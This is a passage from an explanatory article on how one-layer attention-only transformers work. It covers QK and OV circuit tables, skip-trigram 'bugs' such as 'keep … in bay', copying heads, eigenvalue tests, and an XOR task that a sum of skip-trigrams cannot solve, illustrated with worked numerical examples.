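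After "keep … in", the head cuts the loss from 2.14 to 0.43 if the next token is "mind", but raises it from 0.14 to 1.33 if the next token is "the", as in "keep it in the fridge". Training will favour a head like this only if the gains outweigh the losses on average across the training text.

Running the model in the usual order gives the same result. Suppose the head's queries, keys and values are single numbers. The query for "in" is 4, "keep" has a key and a value of 1, and the other tokens have keys and values of 0. The scores are then 4, 0 and 0, and the weighted average of the values is 0.965. If the output matrix and unembedding turn a result of 1 into +3 for both "mind" and "bay", the head adds 2.89 to each, as before.

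If we add a second head that raises the logit of "the" by 1, that logit becomes 3, and the first head's contribution stays at 2.89. The probabilities of "the", "mind" and "bay" become 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. The heads' effects on the logits add, but the second head's effect on the probability of "mind" depends on the first head's contribution.

### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the QK and OV circuits separately, even though both depend on the source token. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. The second run produces the same logits without using the QK circuit.

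If the attention weights are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the formula only multiplies one-hot vectors by constant matrices and sums the results. Replacing one token therefore changes the logits by an amount that doesn't depend on the other tokens.

For example, suppose "hold" replaces "keep" in the worked example, and its OV column has a 1 for "mind" and a 2 for "bay". With the attention weights frozen, "hold" gets the 0.965 weight that "keep" had. The logit of "mind" becomes 0.965 and that of "bay" becomes −2 + 1.93 = −0.07.

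The real model would compute a new attention pattern for "hold it in". If the score for "hold" were 0, each of the three tokens would get a weight of one third, and the logits of "mind" and "bay" would be 0.33 and −1.33. The frozen calculation is correct about what the head does with a token it attends to, but it doesn't show how much attention a different token would get.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes freezing attention patterns as a standard approach and uses it to trace how an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, produce particular outputs. The method captures the effects of OV circuits but leaves out QK circuits.

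For some prompts, an analysis that freezes attention patterns leaves out the important part of the explanation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The frozen analysis correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

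Kamath and colleagues filled the gap by going back to the attention scores.

An attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query side when the key side is fixed, and vice versa. So if the residual stream at each position is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues listed the pairs that contributed most. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some of the heads' attention came from a general search for names and some from a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

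In a one-layer model, this second half of the explanation is much easier. The residual stream that a head reads contains one token embedding and perhaps a position vector, so apart from position, the score is a single entry in the QK table. The remaining complication is the softmax, which makes the attention to each source token depend on the scores of all the others.

### Reading the tables of a trained model

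With a small enough vocabulary, it is possible to inspect all three tables in full. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The vocabulary had 64 tokens, so each table had only 4,096 entries. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and the tables show how:

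- In the QK circuit, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the source number goes up by 1, and it hardly depends on the destination. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.
- In the OV circuit, each number mainly raises its own logit. An entry on the diagonal is about 21.7 higher than a typical entry off it.
- The direct path has small entries, with an average size of about 2.5, and contributes very little.

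So the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In the sequence 50, 10, 49, 3, the head gives a weight of about 0.77 to 50, 0.23 to 49, and almost none to the others. With the average gap of 21.7, the logit of 50 exceeds the logit of 49 by about (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or roughly 12, so the model gives the right answer with near certainty even though almost a quarter of its attention is on the wrong number.

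The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, whose diagonal entries aren't always the largest. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Position matters even less, since average accuracy was essentially unchanged when Gross and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of the attention scores.

They then used the tables to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Testing a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy. A proof that treats the direct path, QK circuit and OV circuit separately takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95% on average. It needs fewer operations because it checks the tables' entries instead of running every combination of four numbers through the model.

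Replacing the tables with simpler summaries shortened the proofs further, but the guarantee dropped to 70% or less. The summaries left small irregularities unexplained, and a valid proof had to assume that these would combine in the most damaging way.

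## What trained one-layer models store, and the errors this forces

Gross and colleagues could inspect their tables in full because their vocabulary had only 64 tokens. Elhage and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so they searched the tables of their trained models for the largest entries. Most of what they found was copying, in which a head raises the logit of a token that has already appeared. They also found many entries that make the model's predictions worse, and traced them to the way a head splits each skip-trigram between two tables.

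### Searching for the largest entries

The search starts from a source token. For a given head, it lists the destination tokens with the highest QK scores for that source, and then the output tokens with the highest OV entries. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the Anthropic paper, goes through one of the results:

| Source token | Top destination tokens (QK) | Top output tokens (OV) |
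|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is, provides | perfect, super, absolute, pure |

Each destination token combines with each output token, so these eight entries stand for 16 skip-trigrams. They include "perfect … is perfect" and the odder "perfect … looks absolute". Elhage and colleagues picked source tokens that show interesting behaviour, so their examples aren't a random sample. They also published uncurated lists of the largest entries for several models.

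The search doesn't need a full table, because the OV circuit factors into AB, where A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E. The column for "perfect" is A times that token's column of B, which takes 3.2 million multiplications.

A similar shortcut works for eigenvalues, which are useful for detecting copying. If v is an eigenvector of AB with eigenvalue λ, then ABv = λv. Multiplying both sides by B gives

BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)

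so every non-zero eigenvalue of AB is also an eigenvalue of BA. BA is only 64 × 64, and the remaining eigenvalues of the big table are all zero. At four bytes per entry, AB would take up 10 gigabytes and BA takes up 16 kilobytes.

Swapping the factors is valid when computing eigenvalues or the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but not when computing the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. The Anthropic team's software wrongly swapped them for the norm too, which produced an incorrect diagram of their two-layer model. They later corrected the diagram.

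Interpreting the large entries is harder than finding them, especially in the QK table. The search compares scores from different rows, even though softmax normalizes each row separately. Suppose "is" gives "perfect" a score of 4 and every other token 0, while "of" gives every token a score of 6. The search would rank "of" above "is" for "perfect", even though "of" attends to "perfect" no more than to any other token.

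Subtracting each row's average would fix this example. But an average over the whole vocabulary gives very rare tokens the same weight as "the", and an average weighted by frequency could produce a different ranking. Elhage and colleagues don't think there is a clear right answer. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* applied the same kind of table-reading to one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using features learned from the model's activity in place of tokens. It found OV circuits generally easier to interpret than QK circuits, and this problem may be part of the reason.

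Another difficulty is that a pattern missing from one head's table may be in another's. Tokens can also substitute for each other. "Harry" and "Potter" often appear in the same text, so a head could raise the logit of "Hogwarts" through either one, and the way the effect is split between them may be arbitrary. Linear regression has the same problem with correlated variables.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an extreme case in a deeper model. Almost every head in one layer seems to contribute to a mechanism for attending to recent punctuation and other syntax boundaries, so studying a single head would reveal only a fraction of the mechanism.

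Elhage and colleagues say they understand one-layer models the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. They know what each entry means and how the model uses it, but there are far too many entries for a person to keep in mind.

### Copying to plausible places

Most heads in the one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for copying. Their OV circuits raise the logit of the token they attend to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Their QK circuits limit this copying by making each token attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly follow it. For example, "is" attends to an earlier "perfect" because "is perfect" is a likely phrase. Once "perfect" has appeared in a text, the model is therefore more likely to predict it again, but only after words like "is" and "looks".

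This is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions about later text. It is especially useful for names. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) compared two one-layer attention-only models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They trained a control model on text without deliberate repeats, and the other on data that was 10% repeats of a small sample. Their tokenizer splits "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters". The last three times the name appeared, the control model gave "ters" a probability of over 97% after "Pot", while the other model gave it less than 4%.

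Hernandez and colleagues attribute the control model's success on repeated names to two skip-trigram patterns:

- An earlier "ter" raises "ter" after "Pot", which is exact copying.
- An earlier "ter" raises "ters" after "Pot", which is copying of a similar token.

The comparison covers a single paragraph and doesn't isolate the heads, so the direct path may have contributed to the 97%. But the size of the gap suggests that copying can strongly affect a one-layer model's predictions.

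The head copies "ter" because it is a plausible token after "Pot", whether or not "Pot" came before it the first time. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives an invented example of how this can go wrong: "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot". Copying favours "dog", because "dog" has appeared and "hot dog" is a common phrase, but the right word is "day". The direct path or another head might prevent the mistake. Induction heads, which need a second layer, are less prone to it because they attend to what followed "hot" earlier in the text.

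### Effects of the tokenizer

Some learned skip-trigrams make sense only if you know how the tokenizer splits text. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, so the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". Common words tend to have a token for each form, but less common ones often don't.

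The models learn to copy a word that appeared earlier as one token but is now split in two, using skip-trigrams such as " Ralph" … "R" → "alph". When the current token is "R", the head attends to earlier tokens that could be the whole word and raises the logit of the missing part. Elhage and colleagues found heads that seem to specialize partly in this kind of copying.

Copying a name works better when the name appeared earlier as a single token, because that token contains the whole name. If the earlier text had "R" and "alph" as separate tokens, the head could attend to "alph", but that token's embedding would not show that "R" came before it. The token " Ralph" is enough on its own to show that "alph" should follow "R". A one-layer model can therefore approximate an induction head, but only for words that have their own token.

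Markup languages provide other examples. An earlier "lambda" raises the logit of "lambda" after "$\", which produces "$\lambda", the LaTeX code for the Greek letter. An earlier "nbsp" raises the logit of "nbsp" after ">&", which produces ">&nbsp", where "&nbsp" begins the HTML code for a non-breaking space. The tokenizer doesn't merge a backslash with the letters after it, so in LaTeX a token that ends in a backslash reliably signals a command. The tokenizer does merge runs of spaces, so one token can indicate how far a line of code is indented.

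Not every skip-trigram is a copy. In "Israel" … "K" → "nes", the output token doesn't resemble the source, and the pattern looks meaningless to anyone who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and reading the autocompletions.

### Heads governed by position

A few heads in each one-layer model attend mainly by position. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one, largely regardless of what those tokens are. Its token-by-token QK table would therefore be a poor guide to where it attends.

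Such a head relies on the position vectors that go into its queries and keys. In the Anthropic models, these consist of sines and cosines. For a single frequency ω, the vector for position i is

p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

This is a point on a circle, and each step forward in the text rotates it by the angle ω. If the product W_Q^T W_K rotates these two entries by ωd, the part of the attention score that depends only on position is

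p_i^T W_Q^T W_K p_j = cos(ω(i − j − d))

The score is highest when the source is d positions before the destination, wherever they are in the text. With d = 1, the head attends most to the previous token.

One frequency isn't enough, because a cosine repeats. With ω = 1 and d = 1, the previous token scores 1 and the token seven places back scores 0.96. Adding a second frequency of 0.3 raises the previous token's score to 2 and lowers the score of the token seven places back to 0.73. The current token and the token two places back both score 1.50. If the head's weights multiply these scores by 10, the previous token gets about 150 times as much attention as either of its neighbours. A full position vector has many frequencies, so a head can also rule out more distant positions.

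When such a head attends to the previous token, it adds that token's OV column to the logits, whatever the current token is. So it can learn that "York" makes some tokens more likely two places later, but not that this effect depends on the word in between.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues also wanted to detect copying automatically, and they chose eigenvalues because copying means mapping a vector to itself. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted set of tokens, and if its eigenvalue is positive, attending to the set raises the logits of the same set. The set might be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as one word with different capitals and spacing. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they are more accurately described as two sets, such as singular and plural words. Attending to either set raises the logits of its own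 members and lowers those of the other.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. The OV circuits of an untrained model follow the same pattern, so mostly positive eigenvalues in a trained head are unlikely to be an accident. A simple way to get one number for each head is to calculate

(sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

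This is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, about 0 for a random matrix, and −1 if they are all negative. (Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the top line is always a real number.)

Elhage and colleagues summarized the eigenvalues for each head in a one-layer model, and 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy to a significant degree. This matched what they saw when they read the tables by hand.

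But a head can pass the test without copying every token. Here is an invented OV table for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Output token | Source "cat" | Source "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 3 |
| dog | −2 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But attending to "dog" lowers the logit of "dog" by 1 and raises the logit of "cat" by 3.

This is possible because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raises its own logit. In general, positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries. Here, both sums are 3, since the diagonal entries are 4 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". The average also counts every token equally, so in a real model it could hide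 a failure to copy a few very common tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also tested for copying by looking at the diagonal directly and by counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Both tests pointed to copying, though the researchers don't consider any of their tests a fully reliable definition of it. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that, instead of copying individual tokens, copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms.

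*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that a head's output can look like copying without causing the model's behaviour. It tests heads in deeper models with prompts that repeat a name. At the first mention of the name, the test replaces the value vector the head reads with one from a prompt that has a different name there. If the head copies, its output should change to the new name, but if it only detects that some name has occurred twice, the output shouldn't change.

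The gap is smaller in a one-layer attention-only model, where the OV table gives exactly what a head adds to the logits for a given attention weight. The table still doesn't show how often the head attends to a token in real text, or whether the other heads cancel its effect.

### Errors from splitting a skip-trigram in two

A head's effect on the logit of output token C is the attention weight from B to A times the OV entry for C and A, so it has the form

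f(A, B, C) = f1(A, B) × f2(A, C)

(The attention weight, f1, also depends on the other tokens in the text.) No term joins B and C, so the head can't make an output token more likely after just one of the destination tokens.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If one head makes both more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They call such entries bugs and found them very common in the tables of their one-layer models.

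The earlier example of "keep it in" already had this problem, since the head raised "bay" as well as "mind". Now take "keep it at". Suppose "at" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the other two tokens 0, so that "keep" gets an attention weight of 0.909. The OV column for "keep" is the same as before, with a 3 for both "mind" and "bay", so the head adds 2.73 to each. The direct path's column for "at" has logits of 2 for "the", −3 for "mind" and 0 for "bay". The probabilities are then:

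| Next token | Direct path | Head | Total logit | Probability without head | Probability with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| mind | −3 | 2.73 | −0.27 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| bay | 0 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The head correctly makes "bay" the most likely next token, but it also makes "mind" more than five times as likely as before. The head's contribution is the same for both tokens, so "bay" is about 20 times as likely as "mind" with or without it. Only the direct path distinguishes between them.

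Different OV entries wouldn't solve the problem. Attention weights are never negative, so if a single head added more to "mind" than to "bay" after "in", it would do the same after "at".

The same constraint applies to copying heads. If one head copies " Ralph" after "said" and completes "R" with "alph", it must also make "alph" more likely after "said" and " Ralph" more likely after "R".

One of the paper's examples involves "Lloyd … Catherine", which probably comes from the name of Catherine Lloyd Burns, an American actress and writer. Another involves QCanvas, a class in the Qt software library that works with images called pixmaps. The tables don't mark such entries as right or wrong, so to recognize an error, a researcher has to know the subject or check how often the sequence occurs in real text.

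A wider model would still have the problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, analyzed a single attention layer without the softmax. They considered functions of the form

y_i = Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) w(x_j)

where f measures how strongly item j affects item i, and the vector w describes the effect. They proved that one layer can represent every such function exactly if the embeddings are at least as long as the vocabulary, and not if they are shorter. So a wide enough layer can fill in f and w freely, with none of the rank limits of a small model. But w still depends only on the source, so "keep" has the same effect after "in" as after "at", apart from its strength. Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose a different module, HyperAttention, for interactions among three or more items.

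A transformer can avoid the errors by using a separate head for each phrase, but a typical model in the Anthropic study has only 12 heads and far more than 12 phrases to learn.

### What the errors cost

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model gains more from this trade than it loses, and the invented example supports this. When "bay" follows "keep it at", the head cuts the loss from 2.13 to 0.43, and a head that could raise "bay" without raising "mind" would cut it to 0.40. When "mind" follows "keep it in", the head cuts the loss from 2.14 to 0.43, and a head without the error would cut it to 0.35. The errors therefore add 0.03 and 0.08 to the loss, while the head reduces it by about 1.7 in each case.

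These errors raise the loss only slightly here because the direct path already makes "at mind" and "in bay" unlikely. If the direct path gave "mind" and "bay" equal logits after "at", the two would still be equally likely after the head adds its output, and the errors would raise the loss much more.

Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors add to the loss in their trained models. They also left open whether larger models make the same errors, but expected that they would to some extent, with other parts of the model partly hiding the effect.

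The closest thing to a later measurement is *Interpreting a Trigram Model*, an online worklog about a very small one-layer model. The model has one head, a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 75 tokens. Its training data consists mostly of random tokens, with some fixed trigrams mixed in. The third token of each trigram is predictable, but only from the first two together. The worklog compares a version that has only attention with one that also has an MLP:

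| Model | Trigrams predicted correctly | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 251 of 277 (90.6%) | 0.71 |
| Attention and MLP | 267 of 277 (96.4%) | 0.80 |

With 277 trigrams and only 75 tokens, many trigrams must share a first token, so a single head should often have the "in bay" problem. It still gets 90.6% right, probably because the direct path helps choose between the candidates, as it does for "mind" and "bay".

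The MLP recovers another 16 trigrams, but this number doesn't isolate the effect of the errors, because the MLP also adds parameters and the head's internal vectors have only 16 numbers, which limits how many patterns the head can store. The trigrams are also adjacent tokens in artificial data, so the percentages are weak evidence about the loss on ordinary text.

An MLP should help because it acts on the residual stream after the attention layer, when the stream contains information about both the source token and the current token. The clearest example is a bilinear MLP, which passes the residual stream through two matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry. One entry can be the product of a number that is high when the head has attended to "keep" and another that is high when the current token is "in". The MLP can then raise the logit for "mind" for that combination alone, and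 use a different entry to raise the logit for "bay" after "at".

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found interactions of this kind in the weights of a single-layer model trained on simple children's stories. For skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head joined an earlier verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon as the current token. A one-layer model can therefore learn patterns that depend jointly on the source and current tokens, but the study didn't test how many of an attention-only model's errors this would remove.

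## Where the skip-trigram description fails

The errors in phrases like "keep … in bay" arise even with a single source token. Another problem arises when several source tokens matter, because a head's attention weights sum to one and more attention to one token means less to the others. A list of skip-trigrams with fixed effects leaves this out, and for some one-layer models no such list gives the right predictions.

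### What the original claim means

Elhage and colleagues wrote that multiplying out the QK and OV circuits puts a one-layer model into a form where all parameters are "contextualized and understandable". An entry in the OV circuit connects two tokens, such as "keep" and "mind", whereas a raw weight in W_V has no obvious meaning because it connects one entry of an embedding to one entry of a value vector. They added that one can simply read skip-trigrams off the QK and OV tables.

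They meant "understand" in the limited sense in which a person understands a giant linear regression, and they suggested that a single attention layer is mostly a generalized linear model. Such a model adds up a fixed contribution from each input and passes the total through one function, such as softmax. For a one-layer transformer, that would mean

logit(c) = g(b, c) + Σ_j s(a_j, b, c)

where g(b, c) is a bigram score and s(a_j, b, c) is a fixed score for the skip-trigram "a_j … b c". Some readers took the paper to claim exactly this.

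The skip-trigram description does not hold for every one-layer attention-only model. A source token contributes an attention weight times an OV entry, and the attention weight depends on all the tokens so far. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote but don't discuss what it means for skip-trigrams.

### How source tokens compete

The earlier example of "keep it in" shows the effect. There, "keep" had a score of 4 and an attention weight of 0.965, and the head added 2.89 to the logit of "mind". Now put "def", the keyword that starts a function in the programming language Python, somewhere before "keep". Suppose that "in" gives "def" a score of 6 and that the OV column for "def" contains only zeros:

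| Source token | Score from "in" | Exponential | Attention weight | OV entry for "mind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| def | 6 | 403.43 | 0.877 | 0 |
| keep | 4 | 54.60 | 0.119 | 3 |
| it | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0 |

The head now adds only 0.36 to the logit of "mind", and the probability of "mind" falls from 0.65 to 0.16. The table entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" have not changed. A list of skip-trigrams would include none for "def", since attending to it adds nothing to any logit, even though its presence removes almost all of the head's effect on "mind".

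Such a switch could help a language model. A head might store associations between nouns that improve predictions in news articles but worsen them in code. If the head attended strongly to Python keywords and wrote nothing from them, its associations would apply only outside Python files. This example is hypothetical, but the architecture allows it.

Calculus gives the general rule. Let o_j be the OV entry of source j for some output token, and let o = Σ_j A_j o_j be what the head adds to that token's logit. If s_j is the attention score of source j, then

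∂o/∂s_j = A_j (o_j − o)

Raising a token's attention score pulls the head's output towards that token's OV entry. Whether this raises or lowers the logit depends on the other tokens. Suppose that a text contains both "keep" and "bear", with OV entries of 3 and 5 for "mind". If the head gives each of them half its attention, it adds 4 to the logit for "mind". If the score for "keep" then goes up by 2, "keep" gets a weight of 0.88 and the head adds only 3.24. Strengthening the attention behind "keep … in mind" has therefore made "mind" less likely. In a linear regression, whether raising an input raises or lowers the output doesn't depend on the other inputs.

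Longer patterns don't fix the problem in general. Suppose k other tokens have the same score as "keep" and add nothing to the logits. The weight on "keep" is then 1/(1 + k), so the effect of each competitor depends on how many others there are. The first lowers the weight by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. A sum of fixed scores for groups of any set number of tokens can match these weights only up to some number of competitors.

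### A task that no sum of skip-trigrams can solve

The examples so far show that fixed scores can't reproduce a head's exact logits. That still leaves open whether they could always give the right prediction. Adhikari credits Buck Shlegeris with the argument that a one-layer attention-only transformer can represent more than skip-grams can. The cleanest demonstration is a task with only four strings, in which the model sees three letters and has to predict the fourth:

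| First | Second | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Q | T |
| A | D | Q | F |
| B | C | Q | F |
| B | D | Q | T |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Either letter on its own doesn't help predict the answer, because the answer is T half the time after each of A, B, C and D. The current token is always Q, so bigrams don't help either.

To prove that fixed scores can't solve the task, let d be the logit of T minus the logit of F. The model predicts T if d is positive and F if it is negative. In a sum of bigram and skip-trigram scores,

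d(first, second) = k + u(first) + v(second)

where k comes from Q, and u and v come from the two earlier letters. The scores may even depend on position. Adding the two strings that should end in T gives

d(A, C) + d(B, D) = 2k + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D)

Adding the two that should end in F gives exactly the same total:

d(A, D) + d(B, C) = 2k + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D)

If all four predictions were right, the first total would be positive and the second negative. The two totals are equal, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

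The loss is worse than "one wrong out of four" suggests. It is log(1 + e^(−d)) when the answer is T and log(1 + e^d) when it is F. The function log(1 + e^x) is convex, so its average over the four strings is at least its value at the average of the four exponents. That average is

[−d(A, C) − d(B, D) + d(A, D) + d(B, C)] / 4 = 0

so, with equally common strings, the average loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A model that ignores the letters and gives T and F a probability of one half each does just as well.

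One attention layer with two heads can solve the task. Here is a version with small scores, where all the scores are for attention from Q:

| Source token | Head 1: score | Head 1: adds | Head 2: score | Head 2: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | 5 to T | 0 | 5 to F |
| D | 0 | 5 to F | 0 | 5 to T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

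For the sequence ACQ, A and Q have scores of −10 in head 1 and C has 0, so C gets a weight of 0.9999 and the head adds 5 to the logit of T. In head 2, A has a score of 10 and takes nearly all the attention, leaving C with a weight of 0.00005. The total logits are about 5 for T and 0 for F, which gives T a probability of 0.993.

With BCQ, the heads swap roles. Head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to C, and the model predicts F. The same thing happens when D is the second letter, except that T and F are exchanged. So head 1 handles the strings that start with A, and head 2 handles those that start with B. The average loss is about 0.007.

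A single head isn't enough, even with help from the direct path. Its logit difference is

d = k + (Σ_j e^(s_j) o_j) / (Σ_j e^(s_j))

where o_j is now the OV entry for T minus the one for F. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

d × Σ_j e^(s_j) = Σ_j e^(s_j) (o_j + k)

The right-hand side is a sum of separate contributions from the first letter, the second letter and Q. The denominator is always positive, so this sum has the same sign as d, and the earlier proof rules out a solution. Competition changes the sizes of a single head's effects, but XOR requires two heads that compete in different ways.

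Searching these tables for large entries would be misleading. The highest scores belong to B in head 1 and A in head 2, but neither adds anything to the logits. The sources that affect the prediction have middling scores, and their effects seem to cancel out because C raises T in one head and F in the other. To see what the model does, a researcher has to compare the scores within each head and know that A and B never appear together.

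### Competing patterns and the protein analogy

One answer to this objection is that skip-trigrams were always meant as names for pairs of entries in the QK and OV circuits, and that such patterns naturally compete. Proteins compete in a similar way. Each protein has some affinity for binding to each of several others, and one that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly. The weaker protein still has a binding affinity, but to predict what happens in a mixture, a biologist also has to know what else is present.

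On this view, "def" blocks "keep" in the example above, and the entry for "keep … in mind" still correctly describes how the head would act without a stronger competitor. Elhage and colleagues showed independence between heads, but not between the patterns inside one head.

The algebra in this answer is right, but the answer is less convincing as a defence of the remark that one can simply read off skip-trigrams, because a table of affinities doesn't list what binds to what.

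The remaining disagreement is largely about what "understandable" means. By a strict standard, a parameter is understandable if a person can tell what role it plays without looking at the other parameters or the training data. The score of 10 for B in head 1 doesn't meet this standard. It matters only because C and D have lower scores in the same row and have an effect when the head attends to them. By a looser standard, a person only needs to know where the number goes in the formula, so every entry in the tables is understandable.

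### Other things one attention layer can do

Competition could produce several other behaviours that a list of skip-trigrams would miss. The ones below are plausible guesses about trained models, not measured results.

- **Fading with distance.** "Keep … in mind" usually spans only a few words. A head can lower the attention score as the distance grows, so that a "keep" from three paragraphs ago has no effect. When no useful source is nearby, the head can attend to the token that marks the start of the text and add little or nothing.
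- **Ranking patterns.** One skip-trigram can prevent another from having an effect, as "def" did above.
- **Detecting the kind of text.** Tokens such as "return" and "yield" are common in Python and less so in novels. A head can attend to any of them from every destination and raise all the tokens that are frequent in code, whatever the current token is.
- **Using the previous token.** A head governed by position can help with "can't" and "don't", which a tokenizer may split before the "'t". The current token is the same in both cases, and the token before it shows which word it belongs to.

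A head can also treat repeated source tokens in different ways. Suppose that it attends only to copies of one source token and to the token at the start of the text, which adds nothing. The table shows the total attention on the source token for two choices of scores:

| Copies of the source | Source scores 10, start scores 0 | Source scores 0, start scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.007 |
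| 2 | 0.99998 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.999995 | 0.063 |

An attention head's output can depend on whether the source token is present, with further copies making no difference, or it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A skip-trigram "A … B C" with a fixed score for each copy of A could describe the second kind of head fairly well, but not the first.

Some small trained models clearly rely on competition for attention. In the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers, the number 10 gets all the attention if every number is 10 and almost none if 50 is present. Fixed scores could also solve the task, for example by giving each number a large penalty for every larger number in the sequence, but the trained models use the softmax instead.

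The evidence from language models is thin. Participants in an informal project tried to test the approximation on trained models and concluded that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe a model somewhat but not excellently. The summary leaves out which models they tested, how they measured the fit and how much the loss rose when they replaced a model with its skip-trigrams. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt that the description is nearly exact, but it doesn't show how inaccurate it is.

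### Do the weights make sense without the data?

Researchers also can't tell from the weights alone how much competition between sources affects a model's predictions, because that depends on which tokens occur together in real text. If "keep" appeared in the training text only alongside a stronger competitor, the tables would contain a large entry for "keep … in mind" that hardly ever affects a prediction. But if two strong sources never appear together, like A and B in the XOR task, their competition with each other doesn't matter, and a much simpler description of the head is accurate.

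Critics of the skip-trigram reading therefore expect the internals of models in general to depend on facts about the data, and they doubt any method that tries to work without them.

The opposing argument is about safety. Data is useful, much as a programmer learns about an unfamiliar program by watching it run, but an explanation that holds only for familiar text may fail on inputs unlike those the researcher studied. In the protein analogy, a table of all binding affinities is harder to use in practice than a list of which proteins block which, but only the table lets us predict what happens in a new mixture.

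An early, informal study at Anthropic of how models do arithmetic used only arithmetic expressions, and clear patterns soon appeared. The explanation they suggested failed on the full range of training text, because the components that seemed to do arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main function.

For one-layer attention-only models, the two positions are compatible. The tables and the softmax together describe the model completely, without reference to the data, which is why the accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full description is too large for a person to use, and shortening it requires deciding which combinations of tokens matter.

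### Skip-trigrams that share a source token

Toy experiments from 2023 show how the skip-trigram description can mislead researchers. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance. They chose skip-trigrams with the same source token but different destinations and outputs, such as

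[0] … [1] → [4]

[0] … [2] → [5]

They called these "OV-incoherent". As with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a single head that attends to [0] can't promote [4] in one context and [5] in the other.

The researchers therefore expected each head to handle only one such pattern. When the data contained more patterns than the model had heads, they found each pattern spread over at least two heads. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature, though here the combinations would be of attention heads. They warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

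At that point they didn't know what algorithm the model was using. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked one out two months later from a simpler model with two heads, and described it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). It handles many patterns at once with no errors:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token. At [1] it raises the logit of [4], and at [2] it raises the logit of [5], as if [0] had appeared.
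2. Head 1 attends to [0] if it is present and adds nothing. If [0] is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and adds the exact opposite of what head 0 adds.

Suppose that the heads change the logits by 5 and the vocabulary has 12 tokens:

| Current token | Is [0] present? | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
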